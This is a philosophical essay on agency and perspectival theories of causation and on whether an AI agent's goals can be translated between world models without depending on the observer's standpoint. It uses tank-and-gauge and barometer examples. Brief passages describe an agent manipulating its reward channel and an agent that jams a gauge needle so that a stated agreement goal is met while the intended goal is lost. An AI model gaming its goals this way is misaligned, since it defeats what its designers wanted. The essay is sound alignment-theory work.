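# Agency and perspectival theories of causation, and whether values can be translated independently of the observer

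## Translating values between world models, and the argument from perspective

Agency theories of causation explain cause and effect in terms of what an agent could bring about. Perspectival theories hold that what counts as a cause or an effect depends on the standpoint of someone deliberating about what to do. Both come from the philosophy of science, and philosophers have mostly debated them in relation to physics, but they also matter for translating goals between world models. An agent that learns may replace its whole description of the world, and its goals then need to be restated in terms of the new one. Some goals make no sense without causal facts, and if those facts vary with the observer, the restated goals may vary too.

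### Goals that lose their terms

Peter de Blanc (2011) gave the problem its usual formulation in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. A world model, or ontology, is the set of states or variables, with their dynamics, that an agent uses to predict and evaluate. A utility function U: O₀ → ℝ assigns a number to each state in the model's set of states, O₀, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. The function is undefined outside O₀, so if the agent comes to trust a different model, with states O₁, its goal is undefined on every state it now believes in.

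De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep some region of space at a particular temperature. The goal is easy to write down, because the movement of the atoms in the region determines the temperature. If the agent is then given a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The region's temperature hasn't changed, but the agent can no longer work out what it is or whether to act.

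An agent whose goal is about the world needs value translation when its world model changes, which means restating a utility function U defined on the old model as a utility function on the new one. Defining utility on the agent's sensory inputs would avoid this, since these stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, one the agent may try to manipulate. De Blanc's procedure for value translation matches the behaviour of the two models to get a map φ from new states to old ones, and then scores a new state s by U(φ(s)).

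A capable agent probably needs a world model, and so probably faces the translation problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, describes the theorem of *General agents contain world models* (2025): if an agent generalises across a large enough family of multi-step goals, an algorithm can extract the transition probabilities of its environment from its policy alone. For goals that chain *n* sub-goals, the error in each extracted probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. But the extracted model is expressed in a particular set of hidden variables, and the survey raises the question of whose variables they are.

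Two models can make identical predictions and still divide the world up differently, so there may be many maps between them and no reason to prefer one. A canonical target, a structure that every adequate model of the same world shares, would remove the need to choose. Call this structure *C*, and suppose c₀ maps the old model's states to it and c₁ maps the new model's states to it. If the old utility function depends on a state only through its image in *C*, so that U = V∘c₀ for some V, then the translated function is V∘c₁.

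One candidate for such a structure uses only observed regularities. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of everything they both observe but explain their observations by different hidden variables. They prove that Alice can be sure her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, exactly when hers meets two conditions. The observations must be independent of one another once its value is known (mediation), and each observation alone must be enough to determine it (redundancy). Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium. Each of several well-separated chunks of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the chunks' microscopic states are independent. De Blanc's agent therefore has a smaller problem than it first seemed, because the temperature will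 be a function of the hidden variables in any new model where those variables account for the correlations between the chunks.

Both conditions, though, concern joint probabilities only. Some goals need more than that.

### Seeing and setting

The observational structure of a set of variables is their joint probabilities when nobody intervenes. Their interventional structure is how each variable would respond to interventions on the others, where an intervention is a change to one variable that affects others only through that variable. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats these as the lower two levels of a hierarchy, with counterfactuals above them. Each level determines the one below it, and the observational level is the case of an intervention that sets nothing. A lower level does not generally determine the one above it, because the same joint probabilities can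 fit several interventional structures.

A causal graph is the usual way to write interventional structure down. Each variable is a node, arrows run into it from its direct causes (its parents), and no path of arrows leads back to where it began. As Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, set it out, a graph fits a joint distribution if the distribution factorises as

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ⱼ p(xⱼ | paⱼ),

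where paⱼ stands for the values of the parents of Xⱼ. On the causal reading each factor describes a separate mechanism, which one could in principle alter while leaving the rest alone.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses such an alteration. Computing the effect of do(X = x) involves deleting every arrow into X, fixing X at x, and leaving all the other mechanisms unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y after someone sets X to x, while P(Y | X = x) is its distribution after someone only observes that X has that value. *Causation and Manipulability*, the philosopher James Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with a barometer. Atmospheric pressure affects both the barometer reading and the weather, so a low reading is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the chance of one.

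Suppose a water tank has a gauge. The tank level L and the gauge reading G are each either full or empty. Each is full half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. These facts determine the observational structure, in which both are full with probability 0.45, both are empty with probability 0.45, and each kind of mismatch has probability 0.05.

Two causal graphs fit these numbers. In L→G, the tank drives the gauge, as in an ordinary float gauge, and the joint distribution factorises as P(L)P(G | L). In G→L, the gauge drives the tank, as when somebody turns a dial and a slightly unreliable pump fills or drains the tank to match, and the factorisation is P(G)P(L | G). In both graphs, the probability that the tank is full and the gauge reads full is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

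| | Tank drives gauge (L→G) | Gauge drives tank (G→L) |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge full, given that someone sees the tank full | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gauge full, given that someone sets the tank to full | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Tank full, given that someone sees the gauge full | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tank full, given that someone sets the gauge to full | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The 0.5 entries come from the deleted arrows. *Quantum causal modelling* (2015) gives the general rule that setting a cause leaves the probability of the effect given the cause unchanged, while setting an effect breaks the process that normally produces it and so removes the correlation.

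Gentler interventions show the same asymmetry. Suppose the tank drives the gauge and the owner starts refilling more often, so that the tank is full 80% of the time. The gauge still agrees with the tank 90% of the time. If we wrongly treat the gauge as the cause, this one change looks like two. The gauge now reads full 74% of the time, up from 50%, and the probability that the tank is full when the gauge reads full rises from 0.9 to about 0.97. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) states this as a general assumption about mechanisms, that an intervention on the cause changes one term of the causal factorisation and will often change both terms of the reversed one.

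Suppose the owner wants the gauge to report the tank's level. A utility function defined on the joint probabilities can reward agreement between L and G, and the probability of agreement is the same on both graphs. But if a leak empties the tank faster than any pump can refill it, the gauge reads empty with probability 0.9 on the first graph and still reads full half the time on the second. An agent whose goal is agreement could also jam the needle at full and keep the tank full. Agreement would then be perfect, although the gauge would report nothing about the tank. The owner's goal requires the gauge to respond to the tank's level, and a translation that keeps only the joint probabilities loses that requirement.

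Natural latents do not help here. L and G have no exact natural latent because neither variable determines the other. Knowing the gauge reading still leaves about 0.47 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty about the tank. Any approximate natural latent would be the same on both graphs, because its definition uses only numbers that the graphs share.

Rewriting equations can also remove some of their causal content. Woodward's entry gives the example of Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V are error terms. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. This equation and the first one together have the same solutions as the original pair. Read causally, however, the original pair implies that intervening on Y changes Z, while the new pair implies that it does not. An agent simplifying its model could make this substitution without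 noticing that it had changed the model's causal content.

More observations of the same kind do not help either when the situations that would separate competing models never occur. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove that any method that learns from observation alone has, in the worst case, an expected error about interventions of at least half the largest disagreement between any two models that still fit the data. They also ran a test with handwritten digits whose ink hue tracked the size of the digit. Image classifiers trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. When the experimenters edited single digits, the classifiers disagreed with shape-based labels in 26% of cases, as often as hue-based labels do. The experimenters could tell whether a given classifier was using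 shape or hue only by editing the images, which took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

### What makes a change an intervention

Everything so far assumes that we can recognise an intervention. Woodward gives conditions for a process I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y. For example, X could be the tank level, Y the gauge reading, and I somebody filling the tank with a hose.

- I must be the only cause of X, so the hose overrides whatever normally fixes the level.
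- I must not directly cause Y by a route that avoids X. The person with the hose must not knock the gauge.
- I must not itself have a cause that affects Y by a route avoiding X. If a power cut sends somebody out with the hose and also freezes the gauge, the test is spoiled.
- I must leave the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y. The gauge's battery, for example, should not run down meanwhile.

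All four contain the word "cause" or something that implies it. Woodward accepts this and calls intervention "an unambiguously causal notion", so nobody can use it to define causation in non-causal terms. He denies that the circle is vicious. To check whether the hose qualifies, one needs to know a good deal about hoses, power cuts and batteries, but one need not already know whether the tank drives the gauge, since otherwise experiments would teach us nothing.

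Janzing and Garrido Mejia are less comfortable. They allow that whether a knob acts on only one voltage may have a clear answer in a device whose wiring we can inspect, but the same question may not have one for something like gross national product. We need a causal model to say which of the policies that raise GNP are interventions on GNP itself and which are interventions on several other things that raise it along the way, but the intervention was supposed to supply that model.

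### The smallest states that still predict

If we set that worry aside for now and assume the interventions are given, there are two versions of a standard method for reducing a model to the distinctions that matter for prediction.

The observational version belongs to computational mechanics, a branch of the theory of complex systems. Two past histories are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that may happen next, and each class of equivalent histories is one state. *The Elusive Present* (2015) describes the result as the coarsest partition of the past in which all the histories in a cell give the same prediction. The field calls these observationally minimal predictive states "causal states", an unfortunate name here because the definition involves no interventions. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that they are minimal sufficient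 statistics, which means that any other set of states that predicts equally well determines them.

The interventional version has a stricter definition of equivalence. Two histories are equivalent only if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every sequence of actions the agent might take. The model takes actions as outside inputs and does not predict them, so they can serve as interventions. The resulting equivalence classes are the interventionally minimal predictive states, the coarsest states that preserve predictions about what would happen if the agent took different actions.

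Asking more questions can require more states, but dropping information that predicts without causing can reduce the number needed. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, give an example in which a horizontal bar in an image makes a person's behaviour more likely. A vertical bar also goes with the behaviour, but only because a hidden common cause produces both, so painting a vertical bar into the image has no effect. Images with and without a vertical bar are therefore separated when grouped by the behaviour one should expect on seeing them (the observational grouping), but not when grouped by the behaviour that would follow if someone put them there (the causal grouping). They prove that the causal grouping is a coarsening of the observational one in all cases except a set of measure zero. The same two definitions distinguish our graphs. If the tank drives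 the gauge, the readings "full" and "empty" are different evidence about the tank, but setting the gauge to either one leaves the tank full with probability 0.5. If the gauge drives the tank, the readings differ both as evidence about the tank and as ways of changing it.

The best support for treating interventionally minimal states as a canonical target is a theorem in *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025), a paper on building efficient simulated worlds for testing AI agents before release. It starts from an agent's interface, meaning its possible actions, the possible outcomes, and the statistical relation between sequences of the two. Many world models generate the same interface, but every one that the agent could compute in real time reduces to a single minimal model, the ε-transducer, whose states are exactly the interventionally minimal ones. This model therefore comes very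 close to meeting the definition of a canonical target. It also preserves the difference between setting and seeing, as far as the agent's actions reach, so it might still be able to express the owner's goal for the gauge. However, a utility function defined on the minimal model cannot distinguish between states that the model merges.

Rosas and colleagues prove that the minimal model is unique for a given interface, but changing what the model takes as its input can change the result drastically. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the environment has one hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, the other leaves it unchanged, and the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit after each action. If the agent can take any sequence of actions, the minimal model needs infinitely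 many states, because every further hold adds another reading of the same bit and so another possible degree of belief about it. If the environment is instead connected to a simple controller that never holds more than twice before resetting, the minimal model of the two together has five states. Each model is canonical for a different question, since the infinite one covers whatever an agent might do and the five-state one covers only what this controller does.

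### The argument from perspective

The argument against interventional structure as a canonical target now takes five steps.

1. The world fixes a canonical target, and who models the world makes no difference to it.
2. Some values need causal structure, so the target must include interventional structure.
3. Interventional structure depends on the modelling agent's standpoint: what the agent can know before it acts, what it can control, and which variables it uses.
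4. Agents can differ in standpoint, and when they do, no further fact makes one of them right.
5. So interventional structure is not a canonical target.

Step 1 makes explicit why the target had to be "canonical". If the target varied with the modeller, choosing a target would mean choosing a modeller, which would bring back the arbitrary choice. Step 2 states the point of the tank and gauge example. Step 5 doesn't depend on it, but step 2 prevents someone who accepts step 5 from falling back on observationally minimal states, because the two graphs are indistinguishable on those states.

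Most of the philosophy is in step 3. One source is the agency theory of Peter Menzies and Huw Price, on which A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Another is Bertrand Russell's claim that fundamental physics contains no causes, which would leave causal facts with no obvious basis outside the agent. The formal work gives the step some more modest support. Khanzadeh and colleagues, for instance, must first specify which variables anyone may manipulate, how many at once, and which results are observable, and they guarantee agreement only within those limits.

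Step 4 is easy to confuse with step 3, but it makes a further claim. Two surveyors on opposite sides of a mountain may get different heights for it because of where they stood, but the mountain still has a height, and at least one of them is wrong. If two people facing each other disagree about whether the mountain is on the left, no fact about the mountain could settle it. The argument works only if causal structure is like left and right. Some recent writing on AI leans toward this view of world models in general. *Constituting What Counts*, which draws on Husserl and Heidegger, holds that people and AI systems each build a picture of the world from their own position, and that we should seek a meeting point between the pictures, whereas others have looked for the one right ontology.

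Under step 5, an agent can still translate its goals through the interventional structure it finds from its own standpoint. Suppose, though, that two agents with different standpoints start with the same observations and both want the gauge to report the state of the tank. If the argument is sound, both could translate that goal without a mistake, and one could still accept plumbing that the other would want to remove.

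## Causation as what an agent could bring about

Step 3 makes interventional structure depend on the modelling agent's standpoint. The agency theory of causation seems to support this, because if causes are the things agents can use to get what they want, agents with different abilities should recognise different causes. Some early versions of the theory do roughly imply this, but in the best-known version, *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), Menzies and Price argued that it doesn't follow.

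### Handles and recipes

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood, writing in 1940, distinguished three senses of "cause". In the sense used in practical sciences such as medicine and engineering, the cause of an event is whichever of its conditions a particular person can produce or prevent. Strandin (2020) points out in *Taking Control* that, in this sense, an event has no cause for a person who can do nothing about any of its conditions, and a cause that nobody can manipulate is a contradiction in terms. This relativity is limited, because a doctor and a town planner may name different causes for the same outbreak of malaria and still agree about everything the outbreak depended on.

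Douglas Gasking's theory of 1955 goes further, because it lets the direction of causation vary. Gasking compared causal knowledge to a set of recipes. We say that heat makes iron glow, and not that glowing makes it hot, because we have a general technique for heating things (putting them on a fire) but none for making them glow. Gasking imagined a world where people have a general technique for making things glow, and using it on iron also makes the iron hot. He claimed that the glow would be the cause in that world. Step 3 needs something like this reversal, but Gasking's analysis is too faulty to supply it. Strandin shows that it requires every cause to have a general technique for producing it and every effect to lack one, so no effect could cause anything else and there would be no causal chains.

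Histories of the agency theory usually also include G. H. von Wright, who in 1971 linked causes to how an agent's actions can change the course of events. *On The Foundations Of Agency-Manipulability Theories Of Causation* argues that philosophers have misread Collingwood, Gasking and von Wright in treating them as the theory's founders.

Price's own approach goes back to a 1929 paper by Frank Ramsey. As Beebee (2015) explains in *Causation, Projection, Inference, and Agency*, Ramsey asked why we treat cause and effect so differently, given that we infer causes from effects as well as effects from causes. For example, we infer an intruder from the sound of breaking glass. He answered that while we are deliberating, our possible choices are no evidence about the past, and what we do "affects only the probability of the future". Suppose somebody bet on a horse yesterday, hasn't heard the result,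 and thinks there is a 25% chance that it won. Tearing up the betting slip leaves that chance at 25%, and so does booking a holiday that only a winner could afford.

### Agent probabilities

Menzies and Price built this idea into their definition of a cause as an effective means, for a free agent, of bringing about its effect. To say what makes a means effective, they introduced agent probabilities. The agent probability P_A(B) is the probability that an event B would occur if the agent freely chose to realise a distinct event A. The agent assesses it on the supposition that A begins with this choice and not with whatever normally produces A. The condition for A to be a means to B is then

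P_A(B) > P_¬A(B),

where ¬A is the non-occurrence of A.

The condition comes from decision theory. Suppose an agent cares only about B, and assigns a value of 1 to outcomes where B happens and 0 to the rest. The expected value of choosing A is 1 × P_A(B) + 0 × (1 − P_A(B)) = P_A(B), and the expected value of choosing ¬A is P_¬A(B), so the agent has reason to choose A exactly when the inequality holds. The same is true if B is worth any amount u and its absence any smaller amount v, because the advantage of choosing A is then (u − v)(P_A(B) − P_¬A(B)), which is positive in the same cases. The agent must be indifferent to everything else, because other concerns can outweigh the reason to choose an effective means, as when people standing outside a house could warm themselves by burning it down but have good reasons not to.

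Woodward's barometer example illustrates the definition. Suppose atmospheric pressure is low with probability 0.3. The barometer falls with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. A storm follows with probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise.

| | Probability that pressure is low | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the barometer fall | 0.79 | 0.66 |
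| Someone sees that it has not fallen | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Someone forces it down | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Someone holds it up | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Suppose the pressure is low on 30% of occasions, and the probability of a storm is 0.8 when it is low and 0.1 otherwise. The barometer falls on 34% of occasions, and on 27% of all occasions it falls while the pressure is low. Seeing it fall therefore gives a storm probability of (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.1) / 0.34, or about 0.66. An agent who forces the needle down learns nothing about the pressure, so the storm probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. It is also 0.31 for an agent who holds the needle up, so the barometer does not cause storms. An agent who could lower the pressure would raise the probability of a storm from 0.1 to 0.8, so low pressure does cause storms. Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares P_A(B), the probability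 of B when an agent brings about A, with the ordinary probability of B instead of P_¬A(B), its probability when an agent prevents A. The ordinary probability of a storm is also 0.31, so this comparison gives the same result for the barometer.

This calculation assumed that forcing the needle is no evidence about the pressure. A theory that explains causation by agent probabilities can't justify this by saying that the needle and the pressure are no longer causally connected, because that would assume what it is trying to explain. Price looked for a justification in deliberation itself. Beebee illustrates it with Coco, who is deciding whether to eat some chocolate. A bodily state causes both a craving for chocolate and, later, a migraine. Anyone watching Coco eat chocolate should think a migraine more likely. But suppose Coco makes the decision by consulting this correlation. The correlation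 is then one of the causes of the decision, and Coco ought to ask whether it holds among people who decide in this way. They reason alike whether or not they are in the bodily state, so among them eating chocolate is no sign of it. Coco can therefore treat the choice as irrelevant to the state and eat the chocolate.

The argument assumes that the hidden state does not affect the agent's reasoning. If the craving influences the deliberation, eating may still be a sign of the state, even for the person deciding. Menzies was not convinced either. Strandin reports that Menzies thought a rational agent needs causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would cause. In that case, agent probabilities already depend on causal beliefs.

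### Evidence, meaning and colour

Menzies and Price expected four objections and answered each by comparing causation with colour. On a familiar account, something is red exactly when people with ordinary eyesight, seeing it in ordinary light, would find that it looks red. That makes red a secondary quality, one that we explain by its relation to a human response. They proposed that causation relates to us as agents much as colour relates to us as observers. They argued that if an objection fails against the account of colour, its counterpart should fail against the agency theory.

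One objection is that the theory confuses evidence with meaning. Experiments are an excellent way to discover causes, but it doesn't follow that the concept of a cause involves experimenters. Menzies and Price replied that looking red is both the best evidence that something is red and part of what it is to be red. Looking red is still distinct from being red, they argued, because evidence can mislead. A white wall, for example, looks red under a red lamp. Likewise, the frequencies in an experiment can differ by chance from the true agent probabilities.

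Woodward finds it hard to see how this view can make sense of experiments. Researchers who want to know whether X causes Y, or whether some third thing causes both, think they are studying X and Y. He asks whether they would be finding out about themselves if the difference between causation and correlation came from their own attitudes. The comparison with colour partly weakens this objection. A chemist who tests whether a new dye is red is studying the dye, even if explaining what "red" means requires mentioning eyes.

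Price (2014) later gave a different answer in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, where he gives up the claim to be doing metaphysics. He calls his project philosophical anthropology, and it explains why creatures in our situation come to think and speak in causal terms. Because Price takes no position on the nature of causation, he avoids confusing that nature with the evidence for causation. But this also makes his theory less useful for the argument from perspective. Step 3 is about interventional structure, and explaining why we have causal concepts does not show that this structure depends on us. To draw that conclusion, we would also need to accept that nothing remains to be explained once we understand how people use the concept.

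### Whether bringing about is already causal

To bring something about is to cause it, so defining causation in terms of what an agent could bring about appears circular. Defining red in terms of "looking red" raises the same suspicion. Menzies and Price pointed out that a child can learn from examples what it is for things to look red, without a definition. We also have direct experience, from an early age, of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. They thought this experience gives us the idea of bringing something about before we have any general idea of causation.

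Woodward objected that much of the learning behind causal concepts consists of acquiring practical skills, which we do not derive from conscious experiences, and that this learning also relies on existing neural mechanisms. Price replies that "experience" here has the sense it has in job advertisements, where "teaching experience" means having taught rather than having watched lessons. The two sides are therefore closer on this point than Woodward supposed.

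Price admits, however, that the reply would not satisfy someone asking what a world must contain to have causes in it. Agency is itself a kind of causation, so the answer would be like saying that bricks are made from a special kind of brick. The anthropological version avoids this problem because it is about how people came to use causal concepts. Our ancestors had to be agents to acquire these concepts, but they didn't have to think of themselves as agents, and a theorist describing them today can use causal language freely.

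In a 2006 review of Woodward's book *Making Things Happen*, which Strandin quotes, Menzies accepted that it is better to give up the reduction and use an openly causal notion of intervention. Gijsbers and de Bruin keep both the agency notion of causation and Woodward's, which they treat as a generalisation of it. The causal judgements people reach through the agency notion mostly remain true when restated in Woodward's terms, so they can supply the causal knowledge that his theory takes for granted. Evidence from developmental psychology suggests that children's causal reasoning develops in a similar order. On this view, agency explains how people first acquire causal knowledge, but leaves open whether they all end up with the same causal facts.

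### Free acts that are not interventions

A free act can also make something look like a cause when it isn't. In one of Woodward's examples, an experimenter checks the atmospheric pressure and freely chooses to set the barometer to match. Suppose she forces the needle down whenever the pressure is low and holds it up otherwise. With the numbers above, a storm follows 80% of the time when she forces it down and 10% of the time when she holds it up, although the needle has no effect on the weather. We could rule this out by requiring that her act not be correlated with other causes of the storm. But that requirement has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a free act, as Woodward remarks about a similar one in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

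The placebo effect is a counterexample to the 1993 definition of causation. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing for their illness, but the attention raises their hopes and this helps them recover. Let A be taking the drug and B be recovery. If 60% recover when she gives them the drug and 40% when she doesn't, then P_A(B) is 0.6 and P_¬A(B) is 0.4, so the definition wrongly counts the drug as a cause of recovery. Woodward's definition of an intervention excludes this case because her act affects recovery by a route that doesn't go through the drug, but his definition uses a causal condition.

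Price accepts Woodward's point and returns to colour for a reply. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described a man in a tie shop who learns to correct his judgements of colour for unusual lighting. We begin by trusting how things look, and then learn when not to. Price suggests that we treat our voluntary acts in the same way. In his own work on the psychology of causal learning, Woodward similarly says that people tend to assume their voluntary acts are interventions, and that they are often right. For example, somebody who flips an unfamiliar switch and sees a light come on has usually found the switch for the light.

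The possibility of correction matters for step 4 because, if agents can be wrong about what their own free acts have shown, the causal facts are not simply whatever appears to each agent. The experimenter who credits the drug has made a mistake, and a better trial would reveal it. Price accepts that causal judgements can be correct or incorrect by a standard of this kind, but he attributes the standard to features that we happen to share as agents, while Woodward thinks it has a firmer basis.

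### Causes nobody can manipulate

Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody can push a continental plate. The colour of the inside of the sun raises a similar difficulty, because no normal observer could survive there to look at it. Menzies and Price rejected the appeal to an ideal agent or observer without our limitations, because some dispositions disappear as soon as anyone tests them. A pigment might have one colour in the dark and change to another the moment light strikes it, so even an ideal observer could not see the first colour.

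Menzies and Price relied on resemblance to explain how events that no one can manipulate can be causes. When an agent can use one event to bring about another, this is true because of certain intrinsic features of the situation, which they described as essentially non-causal. Another pair of events is causally related if its situation has the same features, or closely similar ones, whether or not anyone can manipulate those events. For example, seismologists can simulate the movement of tectonic plates, and the simulation resembles the real fault closely enough to justify the claim that this movement causes earthquakes.

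Woodward doubts that we can describe the resemblance between a small model and a real earthquake without using causal terms. Small models are often misleading because a process that is negligible in the laboratory becomes important over hundreds of kilometres. A good model of an earthquake has the same causal processes as the earthquake itself. It also doesn't help to ask what would happen if humans could carry out the manipulation. The early universe, for example, was too hot for atoms to exist, so it is hard to know how to imagine a human experimenter in it.

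Woodward and the philosopher Daniel Hausman raise a further problem, which Strandin describes. If intrinsic features determine which events are causes, agency no longer seems to be part of the theory's account of what causation is. Agency helps us discover those features and form the concept of a cause, but an event can be a cause without it.

Price replies that Woodward has the same difficulty. Everybody extends causal claims from the laboratory to distant galaxies and the inside of the sun, and the agency theory can equally appeal to whatever justifies this, such as the physical principle that moving an experiment to another place does not change its result. Strandin thinks the two positions are not parallel, because Woodward holds that an intervention on every cause is possible in some sense. For example, there may be no physically possible way to change the moon's pull on the sea without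 disturbing the tides by some other route, since any object massive enough to move the moon would also pull on the sea. Newton's theory still implies what the tides would do if only the moon's pull were different. Price seems right that both sides need the same evidence about remote places. Strandin's point is about definitions, and Woodward's definition has the advantage of applying to the moon directly, while the 1993 definition applies to it only by analogy.

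### Single events

Price moves from the nature of causation to the use of causal language, but another difficulty remains because people also use this language about single events. The agency theory suggests that we accept "A caused B" if and only if we think B is more probable when we bring A about than when we don't. This rule works for a match somebody is about to strike. Its meaning is less clear for a match somebody struck yesterday, since nobody can now bring that event about. We could consider what we would have thought beforehand, or events of the same type.

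Neither repair works for a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy throws harder, so her stone breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Everyone would say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle. But somebody who knew that Billy was going to throw would have been certain that the bottle would break whether or not Suzy threw. If we consider types of event instead, throwing stones at bottles does make them more likely to break, but that is as true of Billy's throw as of Suzy's.

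Some causes lower the probability of their effects. Suppose a golf ball is rolling towards the hole when a squirrel kicks it away, but by a fluke the slope of the green carries it back round and it drops in. The kick caused the hole-in-one, although an agent who wanted a hole-in-one would not choose such a kick as a means to it. The kick might raise the probability after all if we describe it and the slope precisely enough, but it is hard to choose that description without already knowing what caused what.

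Combinations of interventions do better here. Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a gunman who shoots somebody while a second gunman stands ready to shoot if the first doesn't. If we hold fixed the fact that the second gunman didn't shoot, whether the victim dies depends on the first. We can treat the bottle similarly by adding a variable for whether Billy's stone hits it. If we hold fixed the fact that it didn't, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. So claims about single events need more than a list of effective means, and so do some goals. For example, an agent that wants not to be the one who breaks the bottle needs a model with this extra interventional structure.

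### Different powers, the same causes

The last of the four objections is that the theory makes causation depend too much on humans. If we explain causes by what agents can do, it seems there would be no causes without agents, and different causes if the agents were different. Menzies and Price replied by comparing causation to colour. We can say that sunsets were red before anything had eyes, because we apply our actual standards when we talk about the distant past. We do the same when we talk about causes in a world without people.

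Woodward objects that we can exploit a relationship only if it would hold whether or not we exploited it, and that denying this would give human beings "god-like powers". But Menzies and Price do not deny it, since they also think that friction would cause earthquakes even if no one existed. Buzzoni's *The Agency Theory of Causality, Anthropomorphism, and Simultaneity* answers the objection by separating the subjective from the objective aspect of the concept of causation, so that one kind of anthropomorphism is compatible with the objective reality of causal processes.

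Creatures with different eyes could apply their own colour standards to every possible world, just as we apply ours, and sort objects into different colours than we do. If causation were like colour in this respect too, it would be a good example for step 4 of agents who disagree although neither is mistaken.

Menzies and Price, however, thought the comparison weakened here. They held that agents with different powers would still "envisage the same range of possible causal relations". An agent strong enough to move continental plates could learn about earthquakes by causing them, while weaker agents can reach the same conclusion by reasoning from models. If our own powers shrank, we could still use analogy to extend causal claims to things we could no longer move.

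Suppose one agent can fill or drain the water tank from the previous section but can't touch the gauge, and another can move the gauge's needle but can't reach the tank. The water level drives the gauge. The first agent finds that the reading usually follows the level, and the second finds that moving the needle doesn't change the level. These findings are different but compatible. The second agent can also conclude that the level drives the gauge, by comparing this gauge with others whose tanks it can reach.

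Menzies and Price allowed only one exception, the intelligent trees imagined by Michael Dummett, which can observe and think but cannot act. These trees would have no concept of causation. They would have no opinion about which of the tank and the gauge causes changes in the other, so they would not contradict us.

The 1993 theory therefore gives the argument from perspective very little support. It makes the concept of causation depend on agency, but every agent has access to the same concept and the same causal relations. Step 4 requires two agents who disagree about interventional structure without either being wrong, and the theory provides no such pair. The trees don't help the argument either, because the models that matter for value translation belong to agents that act on their goals.

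A defender of step 3 might attack the reasoning by analogy on which this agreement rests. But if the relevant resemblances are intrinsic and non-causal, as Menzies and Price hold, all agents can reason from the same facts. If Woodward is right that the resemblances are causal, then some causal facts do not come from agency. The attack would help the argument only if agents could reasonably disagree about which situations resemble a laboratory model, and nothing in the 1993 theory suggests that they can.

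Price has since come to think that causation varies more than the 1993 paper allowed. In one of his examples, taken from Woodward, a patient dies for lack of antibiotics. The patient would have lived if a stranger in a distant city had arrived with the medicine, but we don't say the stranger caused the death, because we don't regard the visit as a serious possibility. People with different ideas about what is possible might name different causes. They could still all agree about what would have happened if the stranger had come, so they would be choosing different causes from the same interventional structure, much as Collingwood's theory allows.

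His other example is more damaging. He now says that he and Menzies were wrong to rule out other causal perspectives, because agents whose sense of past and future ran opposite to ours would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects. Whether either side would be mistaken depends on whether anything in physics fixes the direction of causation.

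## Russell's case against causes in fundamental physics

Bertrand Russell denied that physics contains causes, let alone anything that fixes their direction. In *On the Notion of Cause* (1913), he called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that survives, like the monarchy, because people wrongly think it does no harm.

### Formulas in place of causes

Russell attacked the law that the same cause always has the same effect. In its most careful form, the law is that for every kind of event there is another kind that always follows it after some fixed interval. Russell observed that gravitational astronomy, one of the most advanced sciences of his day, uses differential equations and never the word "cause". Given the positions and velocities of a group of bodies at one instant, the equations yield their positions at any other. In Russell's words, "there is merely a formula", and nothing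 in the calculation corresponds to a cause or an effect.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* illustrates Russell's point. Suppose two billiard balls have equal mass, the table has no friction and the collision loses no kinetic energy. One ball rolls at speed u straight into the other, which is at rest. The first ball stops and the second moves off at speed v, where v = u. Most people would say that the first ball's arrival caused the second ball's departure, but the mechanics contains only the equation.

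Russell also argued that ordinary events don't guarantee what follows them. Suppose somebody puts a penny in a ticket machine, and an earthquake wrecks the machine before the ticket comes out. We could add the absence of earthquakes to the cause, but other things might interfere, and a description that excludes them all has to cover the machine's entire surroundings. So a law that describes the cause loosely is false, and one that describes it fully is no help with any other case, because a state that detailed will almost certainly never occur again.

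The equations also work equally well backwards and forwards. Russell held that the future determines the past in exactly the same sense that the past determines the future, where "determine" means only that one quantity is a function of others. The equation v = u implies that if the first ball had arrived at 2 metres per second, the second would have left at that speed, and also that if the second had left at 2 metres per second, the first would have arrived at that speed.

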